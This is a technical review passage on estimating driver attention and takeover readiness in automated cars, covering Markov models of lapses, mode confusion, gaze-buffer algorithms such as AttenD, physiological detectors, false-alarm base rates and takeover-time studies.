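The paper gives results for three drivers. All three were more likely to leave the road when distracted, though by different amounts, and the obstacle raised the risk for all of them. The second driver often ended up in the left lane, while the first and third mostly kept to the right. The first two braked often, and the third rarely did. These results are probabilities calculated from each driver's model, so they don't directly measure how often anyone would leave a real road.

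The choice of set also affected the estimated risk. In the paper's comparison for one driver, ignoring the uncertainty made the estimate significantly lower, while using the intervals made it so high that the researchers thought the intervals overcautious. They preferred the likelihood set as a compromise.

The study's main weakness for handovers is how it treats attention. A driver with both hands on the wheel counted as attentive and one holding a phone or texting counted as distracted, so a driver daydreaming with both hands on the wheel would have counted as attentive. Each calculation also assumed that the driver stayed in one state for the whole manoeuvre. The invented driver with one lapse per attentive minute would break this assumption in about 15 percent of ten-second manoeuvres by starting a lapse. Sadigh and colleagues left switching between states to future work. In *Modeling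 and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues later let attention change over time and respond to the car's questions.

### Wrong about who is in control

A driver can be wide awake and watching the road and still not steer, because they think the car is steering. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Janssen, Boyle and colleagues, 2019) adapts the hidden Markov model to this mistake, called mode confusion. Here the hidden state is the car's mode, such as manual driving or adaptive cruise control, and the observation is the driver's belief about the mode. Each mode has one set of probabilities for which mode comes next and another for which mode the driver believes the car is in.

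The framework uses two terms from signal detection theory. In a miss, the driver believes the automation is on when it is off, and fails to act. In a false alarm, the driver prepares to act although the automation is handling the task. A miss is usually more dangerous, since neither the driver nor the automation is doing the task.

This could easily happen in the Tesla Model S of the time. One pull on a lever switched on adaptive cruise control, and two quick pulls added automatic steering. If the car registered only one of the two pulls, it controlled its speed but did not steer, while the driver might sit back and watch. Turning the steering wheel switched off the automatic steering but left cruise control on, so a driver could also wrongly believe that everything was back under manual control.

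Janssen and colleagues represent this system with six modes, although the car had only four. They split cruise control into three modes, depending on whether the driver had chosen it, had tried to get automatic steering, or had tried to return to manual driving. The car behaves the same way in all three, but the driver's beliefs probably differ. Only one of the six modes matches what people usually mean by Level 2.

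With measured probabilities, the framework could be used to calculate how much exposure each kind of confusion creates. If a car spends 10 percent of its time in cruise control alone, and during 5 percent of that time the driver wrongly thinks the car is steering itself, nobody is deliberately steering for 18 seconds in every hour. These figures are invented, because Janssen and colleagues had no measured probabilities of false belief.

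Such probabilities are hard to obtain. Researchers often infer what drivers understand from what they do, and *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) calls for discussion of how robust such assessments are. For example, a driver whose hands are off the wheel while the car is not steering may be confused, or may be reaching for a drink. The number of probabilities also grows quickly with the number of modes. A system with *N* modes, plus one for anything the designer has overlooked, can have up to (*N* + 1)² transitions between modes and as many links from modes to beliefs. For manual driving and two kinds of cruise control, the total is 32, which the researchers cut to 16 by dropping the extra mode and ruling out unlikely beliefs.

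In a strict hidden Markov model, the driver's belief depends only on the current mode, so a driver who is wrong now is no more likely than any other driver in that mode to be wrong a second later. But real confusion lasts until something corrects it. In one of the paper's examples, the driver realises the mistake only when the car fails to follow a bend, and then pulls the lever twice again. To capture this properly, a modeller would have to make the belief a state that persists.

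A driver who is mistaken about the car's mode needs different help from one whose mind is wandering. A chime to prompt attention is little use if the driver is already paying attention. Janssen and colleagues suggest that the car could announce its mode, correct the steering itself, or switch into the mode the driver thinks it is in.

### Lapses with a memory

The two-state model assumes that a lapse is equally likely to end in the next second whether the driver looked away a second ago or a minute ago. *Bayesian Approximations to Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Telemetric Monitoring of Physical Activity* (2020) explains that any ordinary hidden Markov model makes this assumption about the time spent in a state. Few real lapses fit this assumption. A driver typing a short message becomes more likely to look up as the message nears its end, while a driver falling asleep becomes less likely to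 recover as the seconds pass.

Any mixture of lapses that averages 15 seconds still gives the 20 percent figure, because that share depends only on the average lengths of lapses and attentive stretches. The mixture does affect how much of the lapse remains when a takeover request arrives. The table compares three invented patterns, assuming that the request comes at a random moment and does not shorten the lapse.

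| Lapse lengths, all averaging 15 seconds | Average time still to run | Chance of more than 10 seconds still to run |
|---|---|---|
| Every lapse lasts exactly 15 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 33% |
| No memory, as in the two-state model | 15 seconds | 51% |
| Nine in ten last 5 seconds, one in ten lasts 105 seconds | 37.5 seconds | 63% |

Long lapses take up more of the journey than their number suggests, so a takeover request is more likely to arrive during one. A designer who knew only that this driver was inattentive 20 percent of the time could not choose a time budget.

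A hidden semi-Markov model drops the assumption that the chance of leaving a state is independent of the time already spent there. When the operator enters a state, the model draws the length of the stay from a distribution specific to that state before moving to another. *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) warns that the share of visits to a state then differs from the share of time spent there. In the two-state example, lapses make up half the visits but only a fifth of the time. Modellers can also test whether they need the added complexity. *Environmental Risk Assessment via Nonhomogeneous Hidden Semi-Markov Models with Penalized Vector Auto-Regression* (2025) uses a family of duration distributions that includes the memoryless case, so a statistical test can reject that case if it fits the data poorly.

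Hwang applied a semi-Markov model to the seconds after a takeover request. In the model, the driver moves through a series of hidden stages without going back, and takes control in the last one. Each stage has its own distribution of durations, so the model can use the driver's head movements to update its estimate of the time left before the driver takes control. Hwang tested it on 34 people in a simulator. Each person typed words on a touchscreen until a takeover request came, and did this 12 times.

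The model's predictions were wrong by 0.269 seconds on average, for takeover times that averaged only 1.48 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The best of three conventional methods was wrong by 0.282 seconds, but the difference was not significant. The model's 95 percent intervals were also too narrow. They contained the true time in 87 percent of predictions for drivers who took over before facing the road, and in only 60 percent for those who faced the road first.

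A more serious problem is that Hwang fitted separate models to those two groups. A car could not determine which group a driver belonged to until the driver had either looked up or taken over, so the reported accuracy depends partly on information not yet available at the time of prediction.

### More states, changing rates, different people

Two states may be too few to describe inattention, which can include distraction, drowsiness and confusion about the mode. *Driver State Modeling through Latent Variable State Space Framework in the Wild* (2022) found that two hidden variables described drivers' heart rate, facial and gaze data better than one. But the number of possible switching rates grows quickly as conditions are added. If attention, drowsiness and belief about the mode each have two values, there are eight combined states and 56 possible switching rates between them.

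Six rates are enough if the three conditions change independently. *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (2025) makes this kind of assumption, with one chain for the driver's behaviour and another for the traffic. The assumption would work less well for attention and drowsiness, because sleepy people presumably have longer lapses.

Extra states can also make predictions worse. In a preliminary experiment with 16 drivers answering a voice prompt, Hwang found that models with three hidden states predicted response times with an average error of 0.55 seconds. The error rose to 0.72 seconds for models with five states, because they had overfitted the training data.

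The rates need not stay fixed during a journey either. A driver whose lapses last 15 seconds is inattentive a third of the time if they begin after 30 attentive seconds on average, as they might on an empty motorway, but only a ninth of the time if they begin after two minutes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TriDrive*, let the switching probabilities vary. For each of the next 25 steps of 0.2 seconds, their system predicts the chance that the driver's hands will leave or return to the wheel, and that the head will turn away or back. The predictions depend on the preceding seconds and on whether driving assistance is on. At each step *k*, the probability *π* of being in a state follows the two-state rule with a fresh pair of switching probabilities:

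$$\pi_k = \pi_{k-1}(1 - h_k^-) + (1 - \pi_{k-1})\,h_k^+$$

The probability of entering the state at that step is *h*⁺, and the probability of leaving it is *h*⁻. The researchers could train this model on many hours of ordinary driving because hands and heads are visible, whereas nobody can label the start of a daydream this way.

*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) replaces a few states with three continuous measures of the driver's thinking, fits them to each person separately, and finds that they change at different speeds in different people. It is less clear whether fitting models to individuals improves takeover predictions. Hwang grouped his drivers by how they moved their heads and adjusted a model to each group, but this made no significant difference. He had too few takeovers per person (twelve) to fit individual models, so his result is evidence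 against grouping by head movement but does not test individual models.

With so little data, a sensible compromise is to start from the population's rates and adjust them gradually using each driver's record. Suppose the modeller treats the population rate of 1/60 per second as equivalent to 10 lapses in 600 attentive seconds. A new driver then has 8 lapses in 240 attentive seconds, which alone would suggest a rate of 1/30. Pooling the counts gives 18 lapses in 840 seconds, or about 1/47. In a real car, the lapses would have to be inferred because the driver's attention is hidden, so the estimate should change even more slowly.

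## Estimating attention from gaze, posture and body signals

A car can adjust its estimate of a driver's lapse rate only if it can detect lapses as they happen. It infers them from sensor measurements such as gaze direction, grip force on the wheel and heart rate. Software turns these measurements into a score for the driver's current attention or a prediction of how the driver would handle a takeover request.

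### From sensor to estimate

Software first reduces the raw signals to a few informative numbers, called features. It can use a camera image of the face to calculate which way the head and eyes point and how far the eyelids have closed. These are the traditional cues in driver monitoring, according to *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025), and older systems often apply simple rules to them. A wristband can shine infrared light into the skin and measure the reflection, which varies with the pulse. The gaps between heartbeats vary with stress, workload and drowsiness. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so bursts of skin conductance are a sign of stress.

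A trained model or a formula then combines the features. The index in *Driver Visual Cognitive Distraction Monitoring* produces one distraction score every 40 milliseconds from five measurements, including grip force on the steering wheel, time with the eyes off the road and the rate of fast eye movements. A single score can be wrong for trivial reasons, such as a blink being mistaken for a closed eye, so practical systems usually combine many scores before they sound an alert.

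Body signals change more slowly than gaze. Researchers may need half a minute of pulse and skin data for one estimate, and a three-second glance at a phone barely affects the result. These signals are better for detecting drowsiness or stress than for detecting single glances.

### AttenD's two-second buffer

AttenD, an algorithm from the Swedish road research institute VTI, needs only the direction of the driver's gaze. It keeps a count called a buffer, which is roughly Senders' growing uncertainty turned upside down: it falls while the driver looks away and rises when the driver looks back. Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, in *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, give the rules:

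1. The buffer holds at most 2 seconds.
2. It drains while the driver looks outside the "field relevant for driving", a 90-degree circle of forward view through the windows, minus the mirrors.
3. A look at a mirror or the speedometer costs nothing for the first second, then drains the buffer too.
4. When the eyes return to the road, the buffer waits 0.1 seconds before refilling, because eyes and mind both need a moment to adjust.
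5. If the buffer reaches zero, the algorithm classifies the driver as distracted.

Suppose a driver is texting, and the buffer refills as fast as it drains:

| Driver looks at | Duration | Buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| Road | 0.6 s | 1.3 s |
| Phone | 1.0 s | 0.3 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Phone | 0.6 s | 0 s |

The buffer is empty after 3.8 seconds, although no glance at the phone lasted longer than 1.2 seconds. A rule that reacted only to single glances of two seconds would not have flagged this driver. If the second glance had gone to a mirror instead, about a second would be left in the buffer at the end. Because of the 0.1-second delay, someone who looks away for one second at a time has to look at the road for 1.1 seconds between glances to keep the buffer from running down.

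When the buffer is empty, AttenD warns the driver only if the car is travelling faster than 50 km/h, with no indicator on, no braking and no extreme steering. If the eye tracker can no longer detect the driver's eyes, AttenD uses the direction of the nose instead, so it can wrongly treat a driver who lowers only their eyes to a phone as attentive.

Seven people drove a Saab with AttenD for an average of 4,350 kilometres each. For about ten days the system only recorded when it would have given a warning, and for the next three weeks it gave warnings by vibrating the seat. Drivers averaged 564 warnings, roughly one every eight kilometres, but their gaze seemed to return to the road no faster after a vibration than after a warning that was only recorded. Kircher and colleagues judged this from graphs and ran no statistical tests because there were so few drivers. They suggest that a vibrating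 seat may be a poor way to tell people to look back at the road.

Kircher and colleagues also compared AttenD with a simpler measure, the percentage of gaze that falls near the centre of the road. This was about 70 percent for fully attentive drivers and had already dropped to about 40 percent ten seconds before a warning. The two measures agree, but both use the same eye movements, so their agreement doesn't prove that either detects distraction. The researchers point out that there is no generally accepted standard for when a driver is distracted.

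### A buffer for each place that matters

AttenD's original rules do not account for what is outside the car. A driver who checks a side road before turning may lose as much of the buffer as one who looks at a shop window. *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (2025) describes the same fault in current systems, which may classify a sensible glance away from the road as distraction.

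The successor, AttenD2.0, has several buffers. In *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm*, Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher (2021) make how fast each buffer drains and fills depend on the surroundings. A driver needs to watch the sides and mirrors more near a slip road where other cars join, and needs to check the speedometer less at lower speed. According to *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021), there can be buffers for the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments, and the driver counts as inattentive as soon as any one is empty.

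AttenD2.0 reverses some of AttenD's classifications. A driver who stares straight ahead while passing a slip road keeps AttenD's single buffer full, but in AttenD2.0 the mirror buffer may run out. Separate buffers are useful at handover, when a driver may have seen traffic cones but not the car in the next lane. Ahlström and colleagues tried AttenD2.0 with 16 bus drivers in a simulator, where the system checked that they were attentive before they took back control from automated docking at a bus stop.

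The drawback is that someone has to decide how much attention each place requires in each situation. The simulator supplied the road layout, but a real car would have to get it from sensors and digital maps, which Ahlström and colleagues left to future work.

### Predicting the takeover itself

In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to predict directly what a driver would do after a takeover request, which an attention score does not show. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 and analysed data from 17. Participants sat at a desk with a steering wheel and a 30-inch monitor, wearing eye-tracking glasses and a sensor for pulse and skin conductance. While the simulated car drove, they talked, used their phones, read or did arithmetic.

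Each person went through 45 takeover situations: 18 with an alarm for a real hazard, 18 with a false alarm, and 9 with a hazard but no alarm. DeepTake used data from the ten seconds before each situation. Its inputs were eye movements, pulse, skin conductance, the side task, the car's speed and position, and a questionnaire on gender, stress and workload.

The networks made three predictions:

| Prediction | Possible answers | Accuracy | Best conventional method |
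|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Driver takes over or does not | 96% | 92% |
| Time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | Three classes, by how far the car moved sideways | 83% | 82% |

These were striking results in 2020, when earlier systems for predicting takeover time or quality reached between 61 and 79 percent. The improvement is mostly in takeover time. The paper's figure of about two million observations comes from counting every sensor reading. There were only 765 takeover situations, so a 15 percent test set would hold about 115, and the one-point lead on quality amounts to about one situation.

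It's also uncertain how well DeepTake would work for people whose data it wasn't trained on. Pakdamanian and colleagues write that they divided the data at random into training and test sets, which would put the same people in both. Elsewhere they write that their cross-validation kept each person's data in one group. It's unclear from the paper which procedure produced the headline figures.

The label for intention is ambiguous too. A participant who looked up at a false alarm, saw an empty road and carried on reading made a good decision, but may have ended up in the same class as one who never responded. The "over 6.1 seconds" class includes both a driver who needs seven seconds and one who needs twenty, although they need very different time budgets. When Pakdamanian and colleagues divided takeover time into five classes, average accuracy fell to 77 percent. They planned to build the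 predictor into a safety controller and test it on the road.

### New drivers and real roads

Simulator studies still often report high accuracy. In *Driver-Net*, Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) filmed drivers in the University of Leeds simulator from the front, the side and over the shoulder. Their network combines information about the head, hands and posture to classify the driver as ready or not ready to take over, with up to 95.8 percent accuracy.

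Systems that estimate attention usually do worse on drivers whose data they were not trained on. Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, recorded four men supervising a Level 2 Toyota Prius on public highways. A co-pilot took them through scripted scenes that varied where they looked, whether their hands were on the wheel and whether something distracted them. A neural network sorted 30-second stretches of wristband data into four levels of awareness. It was right 93 percent of the time for a man whose data it had trained on, but 54 percent of the time for a man whose data it had not. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time if the four levels were equally common.

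The 93 percent figure is almost certainly too high. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues assigned 30-second stretches to training and testing at random, but a new stretch began every three seconds, so neighbouring stretches shared 27 seconds of data. With 70 percent of the data in training, about nine in ten test stretches would have had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The network could therefore do well by recognising stretches nearly identical to ones it had trained on. The 54 percent figure doesn't have this problem, so the gap between the two exaggerates how much drivers differ. The wristband also recorded arm movement, so the network may have partly learned to detect whether the driver's hands were on the wheel.

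The five-signal distraction index shows a similar pattern. It was 95.2 percent accurate when tested on a new repetition of a task by the same people. For people left out of the training data, its median score was 82.9 percent on a different measure, the probability that it ranks a distracted moment above an undistracted one. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the second is the relevant one for a new car buyer, whose data was not used to train the index.

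Cars differ as well as drivers, and *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System* (2025) notes that models often fail when the camera position, the lighting or drivers' behaviour changes. General-purpose AI models have not been an easy solution to this problem. In tests reported in *InCarEmo* (2026), three models that can interpret images detected distraction with 37 to 61 percent accuracy without special training for the task, while a purpose-built model reached 81 percent. The three included GPT-4o, now an old model, so newer ones may well do better.

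Perhaps the most realistic test comes from Wang and colleagues, whose forecasts of hand and head movements came up earlier. They used 197 hours of everyday driving by 162 people and kept 49 of those people for testing. Their system, TriDrive, also decides when to warn the driver by considering the driver, the car and the road together. For example, a driver looking at a phone may need no warning at a red light but does need one once the light turns green. In manual driving, TriDrive was given pairs of moments, one that human labellers thought deserved a warning and one that they thought did not, and it ranked 72.5 percent of the pairs correctly. A baseline modelled on the driver monitor in openpilot, a driver-assistance system, ranked 56.3 percent correctly, and guessing would give 50 percent.

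Fourteen people then drove their own cars with both systems, for 8.4 hours in total. They rated TriDrive's warnings as more appropriate and better timed than openpilot's, but also more annoying.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's accuracy depends on how often drivers are inattentive. If they are inattentive 2 percent of the time, a detector that never sounds an alarm is 98 percent accurate.

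A hypothetical detector catches 90 percent of lapses and wrongly flags 5 percent of attentive moments. The table shows its results over 1,000 moments of driving.

| | Inattentive 20% of the time | Inattentive 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive moments | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 27% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second, it has so many attentive moments to get wrong that the false alarms outnumber the real ones. This is Bayes' rule again, with *p* for the share of inattentive moments, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

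$$P(\text{inattentive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

To get back to 82 percent in the second column, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5 percent to about 0.4 percent. A detector could instead require two alarms in a row. If its errors were independent, it would then catch 81 percent of lapses and wrongly flag only 0.25 percent of attentive moments, and 87 percent of its alarms would be correct. But sunglasses that cause one error will probably cause another, so the real gain would be smaller.

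The right value of *p* depends on what the detector is meant to detect. The European Commission cites research by Klauer and colleagues (2010) in which drivers spent about 23.5 percent of their time on secondary tasks. A detector of any such task operates in conditions close to those in the first column. Lapses that would make a driver miss a takeover request are presumably rarer, so conditions for detecting them may be closer to those in the second. If warnings succeed in cutting inattention from 20 to 2 percent, most of the remaining alarms will be false, and drivers may learn to ignore them.

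The danger at Level 3 is that a car could hand over quickly to an inattentive driver because the detector gave no alarm. If the driver is reading half the time, which is allowed, 95 percent of this detector's alarms are correct, but the driver is also inattentive in almost 10 percent of the cases where it gives no alarm.

### Looking without understanding

Even a perfect gaze tracker would measure where drivers look but not what they have understood, and understanding is what suffered in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. Gaze can still hint at a wandering mind. One older algorithm that Kircher and colleagues describe flags possible mind-wandering when more than 92 percent of a driver's gaze falls near the centre of the road.

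*Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) used AttenD to judge when a driver needed a collision warning. Its accuracy, averaged over the cases that needed a warning and the cases that didn't, was 60.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some drivers in the data were not inattentive, but observers judged that they needed a warning because they weren't reacting.

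Researchers training a model to estimate readiness therefore have to decide how to define it. Pakdamanian and colleagues describe several earlier choices. Deo and Trivedi (2019) asked people to rate drivers on video, and their model came within 0.45 points of the ratings on a five-point scale. A model trained this way learns to predict how ready drivers look. Du and colleagues used drivers' own ratings of their takeovers, and Braunagel and colleagues used measurements of how well people drove afterwards. Driving performance after a takeover is the most relevant of these measures to handover, but it is also the hardest to collect because every data point requires a takeover. The result also depends on how difficult that takeover was.

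### When the car's questions change the answer

In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026), who also worked on DeepTake, argues that a driver's readiness becomes harder to infer once the car talks to the driver through an AI agent that can ask questions, explain itself and remember earlier trips. In one example, a car approaching roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance may mean that the driver has understood the scene or only that the driver did as asked. The reply may express readiness, trust in the car or politeness.

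Prompting a driver to look ahead can make their gaze much weaker evidence that they have understood the situation. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all drivers understand the roadworks. Without a prompt, 60 percent of those who understand and 10 percent of those who don't look at the closed lane, so a driver who looks there has understood with a probability of 86 percent. After the car says "please look ahead", those shares rise to 95 and 80 percent, and the probability falls to 54 percent. The eye tracker is as accurate as before, but a car that still used the old probabilities would greatly overestimate the chance that the driver has understood.

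A prompt can improve a driver's understanding as well as test it. If the car asks which lane is open, the driver has to look for the answer and may be better prepared to take over. Whether the driver would have looked without the prompt doesn't matter for that handover, but it does matter for longer-term estimates of attention. A model that counted every prompted glance as a spontaneous recovery would underestimate how long this driver's lapses last, and the next prompt might come too late.

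Feng also points out that a vibration, an explanation and a question take up different amounts of attention, so a car that selects among these prompts needs a separate prediction for each. A question can even take up the time the driver needs for the manoeuvre. Adjusting the probabilities in existing models will sometimes be enough, and Feng would add the conversation history only where it explains responses that the other data don't explain.

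To measure how much prompting helps, researchers would have to record which prompts the car gave, when it gave none and what determined whether it gave one. If a car mostly prompts drivers on easy roads, prompting will look more helpful than it is. Feng recommends randomised comparisons in simulators, and tests on drivers and ways of prompting that were not in the model's training data. The tests should count how often a model wrongly classifies a driver as ready, since average accuracy can hide this error.

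Feng synthesises earlier work and reports no new measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown. It may be small for simple signals, since the seat vibrations in the AttenD trial had no visible effect on where drivers looked. Conversation may have a larger effect. Feng cites a test-track study in which talking to an AI agent changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the study's reported analysis does not establish whether they took over any better.

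## How long people take to resume control, and how much time to allow

Even a car that estimates attention well has to give the driver time to take over. The right amount of time depends on what the driver has to do and how much takeover times vary.

### From the chime to a steady car

At the roadworks, the driver has to notice the chime, look back, understand the scene, move to the controls, act and then steady the car. These steps overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while still searching the scene. Takeover time does not include the time spent steadying the car.

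Moving the arms and feet into position takes up a good part of the takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people took longer to move their arms from a side task to the driving position than to perceive and process the request. In the simulated emergencies of *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), modelled drivers braked about 0.2 seconds sooner when the model left out the time needed to switch pedals.

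The first input is a poor sign that the driver is back in control, because a driver can make it before understanding the situation. In the German insurers' study, people switched the automation off several seconds before they first checked the mirror. The problem is worse when drivers are rushed. Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before a hazard. Drivers given 5 seconds took over after 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 seconds for those given 7, but the quicker takeovers were also poorer, according to *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018).

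A first input can also be too weak. Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems on real roads for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. In 2,031 of the takeovers they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

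Their equation for time to collision (TTC) explains how this can happen while the driver is already braking:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Here *s* is the gap, *c* is the closing speed and *b* is how quickly braking reduces the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second is 3 seconds from a collision. Time to collision keeps falling until *b* exceeds 3.3 metres per second squared, which takes firm braking. A driver who presses the pedal lightly has taken over by the usual definition, even though time to collision is still falling.

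Some of this decline is unavoidable because braking takes time to build up, so the recordings aren't evidence that people drove badly. In the recordings, the danger often peaks after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved five seconds after the switch-off. A time budget that only just covers the takeover time leaves the driver no time to resolve the conflict.

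### What makes takeovers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Many of the studies tested several conditions, which gave 520 average takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. These are group averages, so individual drivers varied more.

Much of the range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one of the fastest experiments, people only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds. The average of 19.79 seconds came from people who had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

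To separate such influences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Side task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Visual side task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
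| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

\*Five or fewer studies.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of the time budget mostly to motivation. People with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a driver who takes over slowly may have been able to do it faster. Their statistical model, which adjusts for several influences at once, gives 2.15 seconds for a typical urgent takeover and 3.43 seconds for the same takeover without the urgency.

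In that model, a handheld device adds 0.56 seconds, less than half the figure in the table. Holding a device therefore clearly delays the driver, but the size of the delay is uncertain. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before steering, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mounted screen would be safer.

A driver who is looking down can notice a sound or vibration but may miss a light on the dashboard. Adding other signals to a sound makes little difference to how quickly drivers take over. In a 2019 experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers talking on the phone took over in 2.32 seconds with sound alone and 2.22 seconds with sound, light and vibration. Age made no clear difference in the pooled studies, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions with more caution.

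A car cannot use these data to predict how long the person in the driver's seat will take. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) trained a machine-learning model on them, but the model predicts the average for an experimental condition. *From prediction to prevention* (2026) comes closer by combining a driver's mental workload and driving style with the risk at that moment. Its data come from 44 people on simulated expressway ramps, which is a narrow basis for predictions on other roads.

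### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the studies' average of 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds, which they calculate from 1,143 real-car takeovers that four manufacturers reported.

The realism of the simulators probably explains little of this gap. People took an average of 2.67 seconds in simple desktop simulators and 2.57 seconds in the most realistic group, which included the real cars. The drivers' tasks are a likelier explanation. The manufacturers' drivers were presumably trained testers watching the road, while participants had a side task in almost three quarters of the pooled conditions.

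An ordinary owner may well be slower than either group. People in an experiment expect a request and often get several, and they were about a second faster the second time. An owner whose car hands over once a month is more like a participant responding for the first time. But a crash in a simulator hurts nobody, which may make participants less hurried than they would be on the road. These biases shift the times in different directions, so no single correction converts simulator times to road times. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of the effects may carry over to real driving even if the exact times do not.

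### Accumulating evidence

One explanation for very slow responses comes from models in which a driver gathers evidence until there is enough to act on. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review 28 publications that apply such evidence-accumulation models to road users. In the simplest version, a running total *D* starts at zero, and the driver brakes when it reaches a boundary *a*:

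$$dD = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The drift *v* is the strength of the evidence, and *σ dW* is random noise. When a driver approaches another vehicle, the evidence is usually looming, the growth of that vehicle's image as it gets closer. The time needed to perceive the signal and move a foot is added to the time spent accumulating evidence.

If the drift is constant, the average time to reach the boundary is *a/v*, and the standard deviation is:

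$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{a}}{v^{3/2}}$$

Halving the strength of the evidence doubles the average response time but multiplies the spread by 2.8. Weak evidence therefore produces a disproportionate number of very slow responses. In the pooled takeover data, conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82). This fits the pattern, although other models could produce it too.

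Looking away from the road slows the build-up of evidence that the driver needs to brake. Svärd and colleagues (2021), whose model Bontje and colleagues describe, gave looming less weight during glances off the road, and this improved the fit to real crashes and near-crashes. Suppose a driver needs one unit of evidence to brake and gathers half a unit per second while watching the road. This driver brakes after 2 seconds. A driver who spends those 2 seconds looking at a phone, with the evidence at a quarter of its normal weight, has gathered 0.25 units by the time they look up. The remaining 0.75 units take another 1.5 seconds, so this driver brakes after 3.5 seconds. If the glance had blocked the evidence completely, the driver would have braked after 4 seconds.

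Thinking about something else may have a similar effect. In a 2026 study of pedestrians deciding when to cross, Ma and colleagues found that they could best model mental load as a weaker response to the evidence, and recordings of brain activity supported this.

Support for these models is reasonable but incomplete. In their review, Bontje and colleagues found several comparisons in which accumulation explained the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a threshold, but it did not consistently beat other kinds of model. Researchers had tested most of the models only on the data used to fit them. Twenty-three of the 28 publications in the review also share an author with it.

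The review does not cover takeovers from automation, so support for applying accumulation models to them comes from other work. Wang and Zhou cite a 2019 review by McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, which concluded that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving, and that accumulation models were the most promising explanation.

The active-inference model of 2025 is an alternative in which a simulated driver makes a new plan when events become surprising enough. The model matched how quickly people brake behind another vehicle only with a limit below which the driver cannot perceive looming. If people have such a limit, even a fully attentive driver will take some time to notice a gap that closes slowly enough.

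### When there is no request

A chime alerts the driver that something needs doing. In a silent failure, the driver can detect the problem only from the car's behaviour, which may look almost normal at first.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work by Piccinini and colleagues, in which drivers took longer to brake when adaptive cruise control failed silently than they did in manual driving. The researchers could reproduce this delay with an accumulation model either by slowing the build-up of evidence or by having the modelled driver disregard any looming that the automation would be expected to deal with. In the second version, a driver who sees the gap shrinking assumes for a while that the car is about to brake.

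Mole and colleagues studied failures of steering. In their simulator, an automated car drove round a bend, and partway through each 15-second trial its steering developed a constant error. The size of the error varied, so the car drifted out of its lane quickly in some trials and slowly in others. Participants watched and pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. If the car would have left the lane *F* seconds after the failure, the average response time was roughly:

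$$T = 0.64F - 0.33$$

Drivers took over after about 1.6 seconds when the car would leave its lane in 3 seconds, and after about 3.5 seconds when it would leave in 6. The gentler failure therefore left a larger margin, about 2.5 seconds instead of 1.4, but drivers used most of the extra time before they responded.

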